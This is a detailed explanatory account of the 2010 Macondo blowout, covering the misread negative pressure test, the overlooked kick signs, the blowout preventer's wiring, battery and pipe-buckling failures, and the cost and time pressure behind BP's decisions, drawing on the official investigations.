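The actual figure was about 2,300. But nobody had done this sum for the crew, so they had nothing to compare the reading with.

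The simplest explanation is that spacer lying across the opening of the kill line clogged the line. The Chemical Safety Board and the federal court both thought this likely. *Must read piece for those following the Macondo investigations* (2011), a post on the offshore industry blog Bud's Offshore Energy, describes another possibility, in which the kill line partly emptied and pressure from the well then pushed heavy spacer up into it. The weight of the spacer would have balanced the pressure without any blockage. The line, some 5,000 feet long, could have held enough spacer for this, since about 3,600 feet of it in place of seawater would cancel 1,400 psi. Both accounts depend on spacer being where it should not have been. The Commission thought that once the crew believed the ring had leaked, they should have flushed out whatever had got beneath it before going on.

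### The "bladder effect"

The men looked for a reason for the 1,400 psi. Lee Lambert, a BP trainee who was present, testified that Jason Anderson, the Transocean toolpusher, attributed it to the heavy mud in the riser pressing on the rubber ring, which passed the pressure on to the drill pipe. This explanation became known as the "bladder effect".

The bladder effect does not explain the readings. A ring that bulged downwards could squeeze the fluid under it, but liquid barely compresses, so letting out a little would relieve the pressure, and it would not climb back to 1,400 psi. The squeezed fluid would also have raised the pressure in the kill line. BP's notes of an interview with Vidrine include the same point, that 1,400 psi on the drill pipe should also appear on the kill line. The zero reading on the kill line was therefore evidence against the bladder effect, yet the men treated it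 as proof that the well was secure. BP's investigators found no evidence that such an effect is possible, and the Commission concluded that it does not exist.

The idea may not have been Anderson's. Transocean points out that everyone who attributes it to him worked for BP. Kaluza was still defending it less than a week after the blowout. "I believe there is a bladder effect," one of the two company men told senior engineers, according to Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit*, a summary from the chief counsel's law firm. BP's vice president for drilling in the Gulf replied with several hundred question marks. The federal court inferred that the theory more likely started with Kaluza, whose written version was more detailed than the one attributed to Anderson. Whoever thought of it, BP's well site leaders had the final say on the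 test, and Transocean's crew had the authority to stop the job.

### Why the men believed the well was sound

The crew had no written standard for what the readings should be. Federal rules did not require a negative pressure test, and the industry had no protocol for one. BP and Transocean had no internal procedures for the test and did not train people to interpret the results. BP's plan of 12 April omitted it. The Chemical Safety Board found that the Deepwater Horizon had used at least six different procedures for the test since August 2007. On 20 April the most detailed instructions came from a mud specialist with only a general knowledge of the test. They listed the fluids and volumes to pump, but for the test itself they included only an instruction to carry it out.

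BP also had no enforced rule requiring anyone with confusing results to call shore for a second opinion. Many engineers at BP and Halliburton knew that the cement job had been difficult, but little of this reached the drill crew. Kaluza, on his first stint as a well site leader on this rig, did know about the trouble with the float collar. Some of what he knew evidently didn't reach Vidrine at the shift change, since Vidrine testified in 2016 that he would probably have acted differently with the same information.

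The Commission thought the men had assumed from the start that the well could not be flowing, and had kept testing and explaining until they convinced themselves of it. The Chemical Safety Board calls this confirmation bias, the unconscious habit of favouring evidence that fits one's beliefs. The men had plenty of such evidence. Halliburton had reported that the cement job went well, and the casing had held pressure around midday. The crew had already overcome kicks and mud losses on this well. Tightening the ring had stopped the fluid in the riser from falling, which seemed to confirm that they understood the problem. Vidrine recalled about 50 earlier negative tests and knew of none that had failed.

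The standing of the person offering the explanation probably mattered too. Transocean's appraisals described Anderson as extremely competent. According to BP's interview notes, Kaluza told him, "if you have seen this so many times before, it must be true". Vidrine said that he kept asking about the drill pipe pressure and that the crew teased him for it. He also said that he was watching for changes in the pressure and, because it was holding steady at 1,400 psi, assumed no gas was coming up. But once a leak has raised the pressure in a closed well to match the reservoir's, the flow stops and the gauge holds steady.

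All this fits confirmation bias well, but most of the evidence about what the men thought is second-hand. The pressure data is solid, including the 1,400 psi on the drill pipe when the test ended. Accounts of what was said in the drill shack come from a few witnesses who contradict one another, and from notes BP's investigators took when they interviewed Kaluza and Vidrine. Both men declined to speak to the Commission's investigators. Anderson and the driller, Dewey Revette, were dead, so their beliefs can only be inferred from what they did and from remarks others remembered.

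For the same reason, nobody can say how much fatigue contributed. Revette and one of his assistants were on the twentieth day of a 21-day stretch of 12-hour shifts. Anderson was due to leave for another rig the next day, after most of a decade on this one. The Chemical Safety Board considered fatigue a concern but had no record of how the men had slept. It was equally cautious about whether a visit to the drill shack by BP and Transocean executives had influenced the test. The executives stayed for about five minutes, and the discussion of the readings continued long after they left.

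The Chemical Safety Board also warned against calling the danger signs obvious, because investigators had months of modelling behind them and knew how the evening ended. That warning is fair for what happened after 8 p.m., but it is a weaker excuse for misreading the test. The men could see without a model that one gauge read 1,400 and the other zero, and they spent some 80 minutes discussing the difference. Judging by the survivors' accounts, they do not seem to have discussed the possibility that the well was leaking.

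### The call to Houston

Vidrine told a BP engineer on shore about the two readings. At 8:52 p.m. he spoke by phone to Mark Hafle, a senior drilling engineer in Houston, mainly about how to test the cement plug that the crew would set next. According to BP's notes of a July 2010 interview with Hafle, Vidrine mentioned pressure on the drill pipe and none on the kill line. Hafle said he had replied that this could not happen in a properly arranged test, and had suggested trapped pressure or a wrongly set valve. Vidrine answered that he was fully satisfied, and Hafle did not pursue the matter.

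The record of this call is less reliable than it looks, because notes of an earlier interview with Hafle, on 2 May, contain no such warning. According to those notes, Vidrine said that the day crew had botched the test and that he had run another, with nothing coming out of the kill line. Hafle also said he had not been sure which test Vidrine meant, but he could have asked, and he had the rig's pressure data on the computer at his desk.

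According to BP's model, the well started to flow at about the time the call began. One of BP's experts estimated that oil and gas did not pass the blowout preventer until 9:38 p.m. If Vidrine or Hafle had ordered a new test when they hung up at 9:02, the crew would have begun by stopping the pumps and closing the ring, which would have shut in the well. BP's investigators knew of the call but left it out of their report, which said they had found no evidence that the rig team had consulted anyone outside the team about the pressure. They later explained that the call had come after the crew accepted the test. The federal court did not believe this explanation and inferred that they had wanted to spare BP further blame.

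### The signs after 8 p.m.

At 8:02 p.m. the crew opened the ring and resumed pumping seawater into the well. The seawater pushed the mud in the riser up to the rig, where the driller kept switching it between storage pits. The crew was also emptying other tanks into the pits it used to monitor the well. Because the seawater came straight from the sea, the pits would have filled even if the well had been sound. The usual comparison of volumes in and out therefore had to be calculated by hand. The error in the pumps' assumed output would have made any gain look smaller than it was.

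Until 9:01 p.m. the drill pipe pressure fell, as it should when light fluid replaces heavy. It then rose from 1,250 to 1,350 psi by 9:08, although the pumps were running at a constant rate. The likely cause was oil and gas at the bottom pushing heavy mud up around the drill pipe. In the Chemical Safety Board's model, the rig took in about 60 barrels more than it should have over 16 minutes, and there is no evidence that anyone noticed.

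At 9:08 the crew stopped the pumps for a sheen test, which checked that the spacer reaching the surface carried no oil and could legally be dumped in the sea. The drill pipe pressure should then have held steady or fallen, but it rose by about 250 psi in six minutes. Joseph Keith, the mudlogger, said he had looked at the flow line and seen nothing coming out. The Commission considered it almost certain that the well was flowing by then. Keith may have misremembered, looked too briefly or watched a section of pipe that the crew had already closed off. The spacer passed the sheen test, Vidrine approved the result, and at 9:14 the crew restarted the pumps, which hid the pressure rise.

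From then on the returning fluid went overboard, bypassing the pits, Keith's flow meter and the camera on the flow line. Another Transocean flow sensor further upstream could still register it, but those readings were lost with the rig. Keith was supposed to monitor the well as a backup to the driller, but he worked in a separate cabin and had taken no part in the discussion of the test. He assumed it had passed because the crew had gone on to the next job. He was uneasy about so many transfers of fluid at once but did not say so. BP's engineers in Houston could see much of the same data, but nobody on shore appears to have been watching it for kicks.

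At about 9:18 a relief valve blew on one of the pumps, and Revette sent several men to repair it. Two minutes later Randy Ezell, Anderson's superior, phoned to ask about the negative pressure test. Anderson told him "It went good" and said the work under way was going fine too.

Shortly before 9:30 Revette noticed that the pressures in the drill pipe and the kill line differed, much as they had during the test. He stopped the pumps. David Young, the rig's chief mate, came in and heard him and Anderson calmly discussing a "differential pressure". Over the next five and a half minutes the drill pipe pressure rose by 550 psi. Revette had a crewman bleed it off, and it climbed again at once. Neither he nor Anderson checked the well for flow or closed it. They seem to have been looking for a fault in the valves and pipework on the rig, which suggests they still trusted the test. At 9:39 the pressure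 began to fall, probably because light oil and gas were replacing the mud around the drill pipe.

The Chemical Safety Board's warning about hindsight applies best to the change at 9:01, a slow drift of 100 psi on a busy screen. The crew could have set alarms for changes in pressure or flow, but they had to choose the limits and switch the alarms on themselves. The warning applies less to 9:30, when Revette had already seen the problem and stopped work because of it. He could have found out whether the well was safe by watching for flow for a few minutes with the pumps off.

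When mud burst onto the rig floor soon after 9:40, the men reacted at once, but gas was already in the riser. The pipework was preset to send returning fluid to the mud-gas separator, and the crew left it that way. The Commission thought they should have diverted the flow over the side, which could have given them more time. It also found that nobody had trained them properly for an emergency on this scale. The Chemical Safety Board was less critical, because redirecting the flow took several steps and the overboard system might also have failed under that much flow.

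### The warning from the North Sea

Transocean had come close to the same accident four months earlier. On 23 December 2009 the crew of the Sedco 711, one of its rigs in the North Sea, was replacing the heavy fluid in a well with seawater. A single barrier separated the oil and gas from the rig, and the crew had accepted a negative pressure test of it. The barrier failed during the work and gas got into the riser. Nobody realised until mud spewed onto the rig floor, but this crew closed the well and nothing caught fire. About a tonne of oil-based mud went into the sea, and Transocean lost 11.2 days of work and more than £5 million.

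In early 2009 the crew of another Transocean rig, off West Africa, had also failed to detect gas until it came out of the riser. In its review of that year's incidents, Transocean called such events "the biggest concern" in well control.

Transocean turned the North Sea incident into a slide presentation. In it, the company warned that "tested barriers can fail" and that the successful test had narrowed the crew's view of the risk. It called for high vigilance whenever a single barrier was holding back an underbalanced well, and noted that its well control manual did not adequately cover this kind of work. On 14 April 2010, six days before the Macondo blowout, Transocean sent a milder version to some of its North Sea rigs as an advisory. It said it had also posted a two-page version on an internal computer system on 5 April, where supervisors on the Deepwater Horizon could have found it.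 That version covered only completion, the work of preparing a drilled well for production. Transocean has acknowledged that neither the slides nor the advisory reached the Deepwater Horizon's crew, and it has offered no evidence that anyone on board read the posted version.

Transocean has argued that the North Sea incident was irrelevant to Macondo because it happened during completion and a different barrier failed. The Commission called these differences "largely cosmetic". The Commission was right about the hour and a half after the test, when the Macondo crew was doing much the same work with one barrier left and too much confidence in it. The warning would have helped less with the test itself. The North Sea crew's mistake was to stop watching the well closely after a test had passed, and nobody at Macondo would have learned from the slides that 1,400 psi on the drill pipe meant the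 test had failed.

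## Why did the blowout preventer not seal the well?

By the time the drill crew reacted, shortly after 9:40 p.m., the blowout preventer was the only barrier left between the reservoir and the rig. One part leaked, and another stopped the flow for a few minutes. The blind shear ram, which should have cut the drill pipe and sealed the well for good, closed only partway.

### The parts and the ways of closing them

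The blowout preventer had two sections, one latched on top of the other. The upper section carried the electronic controls and two annular preventers, whose rubber rings close when hydraulic pistons squeeze them inwards. An annular preventer can close around almost anything in the well or over an open hole. The lower section held five sets of rams, pairs of steel blocks that slide in from opposite sides.

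- Three pipe rams could seal around drill pipe between 3½ and 6⅝ inches wide, but not over an empty hole. The lowest of them sat upside down on purpose, which saved time in pressure tests and made it useless against a kick.
- The casing shear ram could cut very thick steel but could not form a seal.
- The blind shear ram could cut ordinary drill pipe but not a tool joint, the thick threaded end where two lengths of pipe meet, so the crew had to keep the joints clear of it.

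The crew could close any of these by pressing buttons on the rig. The deadman and other emergency systems could also close the blind shear ram, but they all acted on the same single ram as the buttons did. The emergency disconnect, which someone had to trigger by hand, closed the ram and then released the upper section so that the rig could move away. The autoshear closed the ram if the upper section came loose by accident, and a remotely operated vehicle could also trigger the autoshear.

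### Two minutes with the well shut in

At about 9:43 p.m. the crew closed the upper annular preventer, Transocean's usual first response to a kick. If it had sealed, the pressure in the drill pipe would have jumped above 5,000 psi, but the pressure varied between 400 and 1,800 psi. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failure Analysis Report* (2014) puts the flow at about 35 barrels a minute while the preventer was closing and 20 to 25 afterwards. Crews normally shut in kicks of less than 10 barrels a minute. The most likely explanation is that the fast-moving fluid wore away the preventer's rubber as it closed.

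A witness said the control panel had shown the lower annular preventer closed, but when the equipment came ashore, the lower one was open and the upper one was closed, a discrepancy nobody has explained.

At about 9:47 p.m. the crew closed a pipe ram, and this time the pressure rose sharply. The ram has rubber and metal parts like those of an annular preventer, but it closes faster, which may be why it survived. It held back about 8,000 psi. But the oil and gas already in the riser kept rising, and the first explosion came about two minutes later, while the well was shut in. The Chemical Safety Board estimated that the gas left in the riser would have run out within another 10 to 20 minutes.

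Someone on the bridge pressed the emergency disconnect button between 9:52 and 9:56. The riser stayed attached, probably because the explosions had already severed the cables to the seabed. The fire seems to have cut off the hydraulic supply as well. The loss of both should have triggered the deadman system.

### The two control pods

Once someone on the rig had armed it, the deadman would activate if it lost power and communication from the rig, communication between its two control pods, and hydraulic pressure, all at the same time. The blue and yellow pods sat on the upper section of the blowout preventer. Each contained two small computers, A and B, each with its own 9-volt battery. A single 27-volt battery in each pod supplied the current that opened the valves, and bottles of pressurised fluid on the seabed supplied the force to move the ram. Any one of the four computers should have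 been able to run the whole sequence.

Several wires in the blue pod were missing or disconnected. Engineering Services' *Deepwater Horizon RBS 8D BOP MUX Control System Report* (2014), a study for the Chemical Safety Board, explains the probable effect. The missing connections produced the same signal as a loss of power and communication, so the pod began using its 27-volt battery to monitor the hydraulic pressure, which it should have done only in an emergency. The drain started on 8 February 2010, when the blowout preventer went down to the well, and by 20 April the battery could no longer open the valves. Both of the pod's computers depended on this battery, so the second computer could not compensate for the drain.

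The yellow pod's fault was in the valve that admits high-pressure fluid to the blind shear ram. A spring holds an iron plunger down to keep the valve shut, and current through a wire coil lifts the plunger to open it. This valve had two coils, one for each computer, and either could open it alone. But one coil was wired backwards, so its magnetic field opposed the other's.

| Coils carrying current | Correct wiring | Faulty wiring |
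|---|---|---|
| Neither | Valve stays shut | Valve stays shut |
| A only | Valve opens | Valve opens |
| B only | Valve opens | Valve opens |
| Both | Valve opens | Valve stays shut |

The deadman powered both coils at once, the only combination in which the faulty wiring kept the valve from opening. It probably worked anyway because the 9-volt battery for computer B had failed, which left coil A to open the valve unopposed. Engineering Services called the battery failure "serendipitous". If the battery had worked, the opposed coils would most likely have kept the deadman from closing the blind shear ram as designed. According to the Chemical Safety Board, seawater pressure would still have pushed the ram up to the drill pipe, but not through it.

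Nobody measured the battery on 20 April, so this conclusion depends on later tests. The most informative was a run of the deadman sequence after the pods had been brought ashore. In the previous test, with a replacement valve, pressure reached the ram's circuit after about 20 seconds and lasted about 30. With the original valve back in place, Det Norske Veritas' *Forensic Examination of Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer* recorded pressure only after 43 seconds, and it was gone at 50, as expected if the two coils had opposed each other until computer B's battery ran down. In the tests that followed, with that battery dead, the valve opened on time.

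The battery therefore still had a little charge months after the blowout, in a room at about 21°C. Batteries of this type can recover slightly with rest, and they deliver less power in the cold. The sea around the pod was at about 2°C, although the pod's electronics kept the inside warmer, perhaps at 16°C. Engineering Services concluded that the battery would not have powered computer B through the sequence on the seabed. This account of the battery's condition is probable, and the case for the ram closing on 20 April depends heavily on it.

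### How the second phase of testing changed the first

Technicians first tested the pods at sea during the attempts to stop the spill. In May 2010 the yellow pod's valve would not open, and in July the blue pod's battery was too weak. The Norwegian engineering company Det Norske Veritas (DNV) then examined the whole blowout preventer at a NASA site in New Orleans between November 2010 and March 2011. In this first phase, the yellow pod's valve opened in some tests and stuck in others, and the pod completed the deadman sequence three times. DNV's engineers had no consistent explanation for these results.

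Part of the confusion came from the portable boxes used in place of the rig's controls. Some had a switch for choosing between one coil and both. DNV assumed that boxes with the switch could power both coils and that boxes without it powered only one. A second phase of testing, from April to June 2011, showed that boxes with the switch powered only one coil and boxes without it always powered both. Some of the tests in which the valve had seemed to work with both coils had therefore used only one. Once the engineers corrected for this, all but one of the results on the valve made sense.

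Technicians also chilled the valve to deep-sea temperature and powered its coils separately and together. It failed only when both were powered. The technicians then took the valve apart and found the reversed wires. They also checked the blue pod's wiring during this phase, so nobody who published before the summer of 2011 could have known about either wiring fault.

The court had ordered the second phase of testing at BP's request, excluding the Chemical Safety Board and barring DNV from interpreting the results. The Board later obtained the results and tested a similar valve with one coil deliberately reversed. It found that a failing battery could allow the valve to work.

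### How sealing the well may have bent the pipe

Even if the control pods had worked perfectly, the blowout preventer would probably not have sealed the well. When investigators opened it, they found that the drill pipe had been pressed towards one wall, about 5½ inches off-centre and partly outside the reach of the blades. The blind shear ram had cut only part of the pipe and squeezed some of it between the flat faces of the ram blocks, which kept the blocks apart. In the Chemical Safety Board's computer model, the ram had still not sealed at a closing pressure of 5,480 psi, and the supply on the seabed could deliver no more than 4,000 psi. The ram had a V-shaped blade to push pipe towards the middle, but Cameron, the manufacturer, had never tested it on pipe held against the wall.

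The Board's explanation for the pipe's position is that it had buckled. A long pipe bows sideways if enough force squeezes it from the ends. High pressure inside can have the same effect, because no pipe is perfectly straight. On the outer side of any slight curve the wall is a little longer, so the pressure pushes on more steel there than on the inner side and bends the pipe further. Engineers combine the two effects in a quantity called effective compression:

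effective compression = force squeezing the pipe + (inside pressure × inside area) − (outside pressure × outside area)

The pipe ram closed off the space around the drill pipe but not the inside of the pipe, which still led down into the well. Pressure inside the pipe therefore climbed, while outside, above the ram, it was falling as mud and gas emptied from the riser. At the moment of the explosion the Chemical Safety Board put the inside pressure at 8,090 psi and assumed 1,200 outside. The pipe was still hanging from the rig, under a pull of 11,600 pounds, so the first term was negative:

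−11,600 + (8,090 × 17.94) − (1,200 × 23.76) ≈ 105,000 pounds

A force of about 75,000 pounds would have been enough to buckle the pipe running through the blind shear ram. Just before the pipe ram closed, the force was about 6,400 pounds. So closing the pipe ram, the one action that stopped the flow, probably also pushed the drill pipe out of the blades' reach. When the deadman closed the blind shear ram shortly afterwards, the ram punctured the pipe, and the well began to flow again through the hole, past the pipe ram, which was still sealed.

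The threshold is 75,000 pounds if the crew closed only the middle pipe ram. Investigators found the upper one closed as well, and both DNV and Transocean concluded that the crew had closed both. With both closed, the unsupported length of pipe would have been shorter and the threshold would have been between about 107,000 and 114,000 pounds, slightly more than the load. The Board argues that seawater pressure pushed the upper ram shut later, after the blind shear ram had damaged the pipe. In its model, the pipe is 5 inches off-centre with one ram closed and about 3½ inches with two, and investigators measured an offset much closer to 5 inches. This is decent evidence for the Board's account, though the load itself comes from a simulation with uncertain flow rates and pressures.

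The danger would exist at other wells too. The well control manuals of both BP and Transocean told crews to start with an annular preventer and then switch to a pipe ram. According to the Chemical Safety Board, doing this when pressure inside the drill pipe was high could bend the pipe across the blind shear ram, even if the crew reacted in time.

### Did the ram close on 20 April or 22 April?

On the morning of 22 April, about 33 hours after the explosions, a remotely operated vehicle set off the autoshear. Video supports this, but it can't show whether the blind shear ram had already closed.

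BP's investigators concluded that the deadman had probably not worked and that the autoshear had closed the ram. They knew that the yellow valve had failed and that the blue battery was weak. But they published only four days after salvage crews lifted the blowout preventer off the well, so they had the tests done at sea but no examination of the drill pipe or the ram. Their conclusion was sensible given this evidence, though they could not have known that a flat battery might make the faulty valve work.

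Det Norske Veritas (DNV) had examined the blowout preventer itself but had finished only the first phase of tests when it reported in March 2011. Its *Forensic Examination of Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer* (2011) identified the off-centre pipe as the main reason the ram could not seal, and the Board's separate computer model supported this. In DNV's account, flow from the well pushed the pipe upwards until a tool joint lodged against the closed annular preventer, and the pipe then buckled underneath. Pipeline & Gas Journal's *DNV* (2011) reported that, on this theory, the pipe had been bent since the well began to flow, long before the explosion.

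The Chemical Safety Board calculated that the flow alone could not have buckled the pipe at any time before the rig sank. If DNV is right, the blind shear ram could no longer have sealed the well by the time anyone might have used it. On the Board's account, the pipe may still have been within the blind shear ram's reach until the pipe ram closed, although the blind shear ram would then have had to close against a very fast flow.

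Transocean's *Macondo Well Incident* (2011) came out in June, the month the second phase of testing ended. Transocean concluded, as the Board later did, that the deadman had fired on 20 April, but thought that the blue pod had fired it and that the pod's battery had run down afterwards. The missing wires better explain the flat battery. Stress Engineering Services, a contractor to Transocean, had already proposed effective compression as a cause of the buckling. Transocean printed the analysis in an appendix but left the idea out of its main account.

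After DNV's report, Transocean said that the blowout preventer "was in proper operating condition and functioned as designed", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *DNV's findings on Deepwater Horizon BOP released*, and that the flow had exceeded what it was built for. Bill Ambrose, a Transocean executive, compared the job to "snipping a fire hose with a pair of scissors", as the shipping news site gCaptain reported. Transocean had a point about the design, which did not provide for pipe trapped against the wall, but the second phase of testing contradicted its claim about the equipment's condition.

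BOEMRE and the National Academies both published in 2011 after all the testing was over, though the full results of the second phase were not yet public. The Chemical Safety Board was therefore not quite right to say that, apart from itself, only Transocean had published after the testing. The National Academies had DNV's and Transocean's work to draw on. The Board's engineers noted that the Academies mentioned the effect of pressure on buckling but did not follow it up.

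The Board could not exclude every alternative to its account. One is that the drill pipe buckled under its own weight after the rig lost its grip on the top. Friction in the closed pipe ram would have had to support about 178,000 pounds, but people in the industry estimated that it could support only 10,000 to 30,000. The Board asked Cameron and BP for data that might have settled the question, and neither supplied it. Another alternative is that both 9-volt batteries worked and the two coils were slightly out of sync. In Engineering Services' tests, a quarter-second gap was enough to open the valve in brief pulses, which might have moved the ram partway.

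The Board also could not rule out 22 April as the date of the closing. The well was flowing freely by then, and with only the middle pipe ram closed, a flow of about 21.5 barrels a minute could have buckled the pipe. The fire on the rig does little to settle the date. It needed fuel long after the riser would have emptied, but the oil could have come up the drill pipe if the connections at the top had failed. The Board's account fits the tests on the pods better than the other published accounts do, but its date for the closing is inferred from the condition of a battery that nobody could check at the time.

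### What the tests had missed

The wiring faults were latent failures, defects that stay hidden until someone needs the equipment. The crew regularly tested the blind shear ram on the seabed, but they could do so with a low-pressure circuit at about 1,500 psi. The emergency systems used a separate 4,000 psi circuit with different valves, including the miswired one. Federal rules and industry guidance called for weekly ram tests but did not require the tests to use the high-pressure circuit.

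No one was required to test the deadman, and Engineering Services found no evidence that anyone had before the blowout preventer was lowered to the Macondo well. The crew could not check the batteries from the rig. A 2003 study for the regulator had pointed out that if the deadman's sensors, batteries or electronics broke, the first sign would be its "failure to operate when needed".

An ordinary test of the complete deadman might not have revealed the faults. It would have cut power and hydraulic pressure and checked whether the ram closed. Closing the ram needed only one of the four computers, so the test could have passed even if the other three had failed. The Chemical Safety Board found that the tests introduced after the accident could still miss faults like these for the same reason.

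Cameron's factory procedure was a better test. It tested each computer alone, cutting the power and then the hydraulic pressure, then repeated the test in the opposite order. With the blue pod's wires missing, the deadman would have fired too early in one of those runs. The paperwork from the pod's 2007 overhaul includes this procedure, with the steps initialled but without the usual signature. Engineering Services could not explain why the pod appears to have passed.

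The valve's fault should have been even easier to catch. Cameron's and Transocean's instructions for rebuilding such valves both ended with powering the two coils together, which would have exposed the reversed wires at once. Transocean's emails suggest that someone rebuilt this valve on the rig, but the company could not find a record of the test. A second valve in the yellow pod had the same fault. The crew routinely used it to adjust the closing pressure on the upper annular preventer, yet no trouble appears in the daily reports. Engineering Services suspected that pressing the button repeatedly might have made the valve work. It had no evidence that this second fault contributed to the leak on 20 April.

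Battery maintenance was another lapse. Cameron recommended replacing the batteries after a year of operation. Transocean's investigators believed that those in the blue pod dated from April 2009, but the rig had three interchangeable pods, and its records did not always show where each one was. Testimony and the date codes indicate that the blue pod's batteries were made in 2005 and 2006 and installed in November 2007. Age probably did not drain the 27-volt battery, because the pod's 9-volt batteries were just as old and still worked. The failed battery in the yellow pod was only about a year old.

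In April 2010, outside inspectors assessed the rig's condition for Transocean. They advised the company to recertify the annular preventers and also made recommendations about paint, corrosion and missing valve handles. Transocean has said the same inspectors confirmed that all the pod batteries were new, but this does not match the dates on the blue pod's batteries.

### Pipe that the ram could not reliably cut

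On 20 April the blowout preventer had 5½-inch drill pipe running through it, and the blind shear ram could cut that size if the pipe was centred. For most of the drilling, from February until about 8 April, the crew had used 6⅝-inch pipe. By Cameron's formulas, cutting the lighter grade of this pipe at Macondo's depth would have taken about 4,400 psi, but the system was limited to 4,000 psi.

The ram was within its rating when the rig entered service in 2001, and it cut a 6⅝-inch pipe during an emergency disconnect in 2003. After Cameron revised its guidance in 2007, Transocean kept the same blades, although Cameron sold a more powerful set that fitted the ram and was rated for the larger pipe.

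At least one senior subsea supervisor on the rig knew about the limit. Transocean's solution was to cut the pipe with the casing shear ram, then close the blind shear ram over the empty hole. The driller could do this by hand, and the emergency disconnect had a setting for it, but the deadman and the autoshear could not use the casing shear ram. The arrangement also broke Transocean's rule that the blind shear ram must cut the heaviest pipe on the rig and seal the well in one operation. BP's standard called for a written risk assessment of any such limit, and the Chemical Safety Board found none from either company.

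The larger pipe did not cause the failure on 20 April, but the rig was using it during the kick of 8 March. If the rig had lost power and contact with the seabed that day, the crew could not have relied on the deadman to cut the pipe.

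## Did pressure of cost and time cause the risky decisions?

On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well was at least 38 days behind schedule, and BP had spent more than $142 million on a job it had expected to cost $96 million. Many of the decisions that weakened the barriers also saved rig time. Investigators accept these facts but disagree about how far the delay and overspending explain the decisions.

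### A late and expensive well

BP paid Transocean $533,495 a day for the Deepwater Horizon, or about $22,000 an hour. The rig was the well's biggest single cost, according to the National Commission's chief counsel. BP tracked the other costs just as closely, and its accounts for Macondo listed about 10,000 items, down to a $15 cargo box. On 17 March alone, the well cost more than $4 million.

BOEMRE, the offshore regulator, traced the cost overrun using the funding requests BP sent its partners. In August 2009 BP estimated the cost at $96.1 million. It asked for another $27.9 million in January 2010, $27 million in March after mud losses and kicks, and $3.5 million on 14 April to install the production casing. The partners approved every request, which brought the total to $154.5 million.

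BP measured drilling speed in days per 10,000 feet. Mark Hafle, the senior drilling engineer, estimated that Macondo had taken about 70, which put it in the slowest tenth of comparable wells. It was also in the worst tenth for cost and for time lost to problems.

BP needed the rig for other jobs. It had to start work at another site, Kaskida, by 16 May or risk losing the lease there, and it had to plug an old well called Nile by 2 July. On the day of the blowout, BP asked the regulator for more time at Kaskida. Merrick Kelley, who led BP's subsea wells team, had written to the drilling engineer Brian Morel, "I know you all are under pressure to finish Macondo".

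However, in February and March BP's managers had worried that the rig would be free too soon, because the wellhead for Kaskida was late. They considered extending the work at Macondo to fill the gap. This evidence supports the chief counsel's conclusion that the rig's next wells added little to the pressure, but the rig's daily cost was still a source of pressure.

### Two lists of decisions

The National Commission published a table of nine decisions that increased the risk at Macondo "while potentially saving time". It judged that each had a less risky alternative.

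| Decision | Did it save time? | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Not waiting for more centralizers of the preferred design | Yes | BP on shore |
| Not waiting for the foam test results, or not redesigning the cement | Yes | Halliburton, perhaps with BP, on shore |
| Not running a cement evaluation log | Yes | BP on shore |
| Making spacer from leftover fluids to avoid having to dispose of them | Yes | BP on shore |
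| Removing the mud from the riser before setting the second cement plug | Unclear | BP on shore |
| Setting that plug 3,000 feet below the seabed, in seawater | Unclear | BP on shore, with the regulator's approval |
| Not installing any other physical barrier during temporary abandonment | Yes | BP on shore |
| Not investigating further after the odd results of the negative pressure test | Yes | BP, perhaps with Transocean, on the rig |
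| Bypassing the pits and doing other jobs while replacing the mud | Yes | Transocean, perhaps with BP, on the rig |

Seven of the nine decisions saved time, and BP's staff on shore made six of the nine without the contractors. The Commission did not say how much time each decision saved, but the rig's daily rate allows a rough cost estimate for two of them. John Guide, BP's wells team leader, expected the extra centralizers to take ten hours, which would have cost about $222,000. The cement log would have cost $128,000, plus about $178,000 for roughly eight hours of rig time. Together, these costs come to about one day's rig hire. The well was already $58 million over its original budget, so savings of this size could not have made up the overrun, and the decisions look more like a habit of saving time than a gamble to recover the loss.

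BOEMRE made its own table of seven decisions. It found that all seven had reduced both cost and rig time, but it was less sure about the risk.

| Decision on BOEMRE's list | Greater risk? | On the Commission's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Using 6 centralizers instead of 21 | Yes | Yes |
| Not running a cement evaluation log | Yes | Yes |
| Not circulating a full well's worth of mud on 19 April | Yes | No |
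| Choosing a long string over a liner | No rating | No |
| Leaving the lockdown sleeve until after the negative pressure test | Yes | Only through the depth of the plug |
| Pumping mud to a supply boat while replacing it with seawater | Yes | Yes, as part of doing several jobs at once |
| Making spacer from leftover fluids | Unknown | Yes |

The two inquiries agreed about the centralizers and the log. BOEMRE marked the spacer's risk as unknown in the table, but its conclusions named the spacer among the decisions that had lowered costs and increased risk. BOEMRE also left out the removal of the mud before the second plug was in place, which the Commission called the most troubling part of BP's plan for abandoning the well. Both inquiries had access to BP's internal records, so their differences come largely from judgment about what belonged on such a list.

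### Eight days of changes

On 12 April one of BP's well site leaders, Murry Sepulvado, wrote to Morel that the rig needed procedures for the casing, the cement and the abandonment. "We are in the dark," he wrote. Morel sent a first draft that day and kept revising it until the morning of the blowout.

| Date | Where and when to set the second plug | Negative pressure test |
|---|---|---|
| 12 April | About 6,000 feet below sea level, after the lockdown sleeve | None |
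| 14 April | At 8,367 feet, in mud, before seawater replaces the mud in the riser | Added |
| 15 April | At 8,367 feet, after seawater replaces the mud | With base oil, a light fluid, down to the wellhead |
| 20 April | At 8,367 feet, after seawater replaces the mud | With seawater, down to 8,367 feet |

Some of these changes made the plan safer. Another well site leader, Ronnie Sepulvado, pointed out on 13 April that the crew needed to run a negative pressure test, and Morel added one. The test in the 15 April version would not have lowered the pressure enough, because Morel estimated that the pressure at the bottom of the well would later fall another 360 psi. The 20 April version corrected this.

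BP moved the planned plug deeper because of the lockdown sleeve, a device that holds the production casing to the wellhead once a well is producing. BP wanted to install the sleeve last, so that other work would not damage it. Setting it takes 100,000 pounds of force, which was to come from the weight of 3,000 feet of drill pipe hanging below it. The plug would already be in place, so it had to be deep enough to leave room for the pipe. Kelley told the Commission's staff that he had recommended using heavier pipe and setting the plug only about 1,300 feet below the seabed.

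BP did not originally plan for the Deepwater Horizon to install the sleeve, a job operators often leave to a cheaper rig that comes later. BOEMRE found that BP changed its mind after calculating that it could save 5.5 days of rig time and about $2.2 million. This is the clearest documented case of a saving that led to a riskier plan. But Hafle and Kelley were looking at the figures in January, before the Deepwater Horizon started drilling at Macondo and before most of the overrun.

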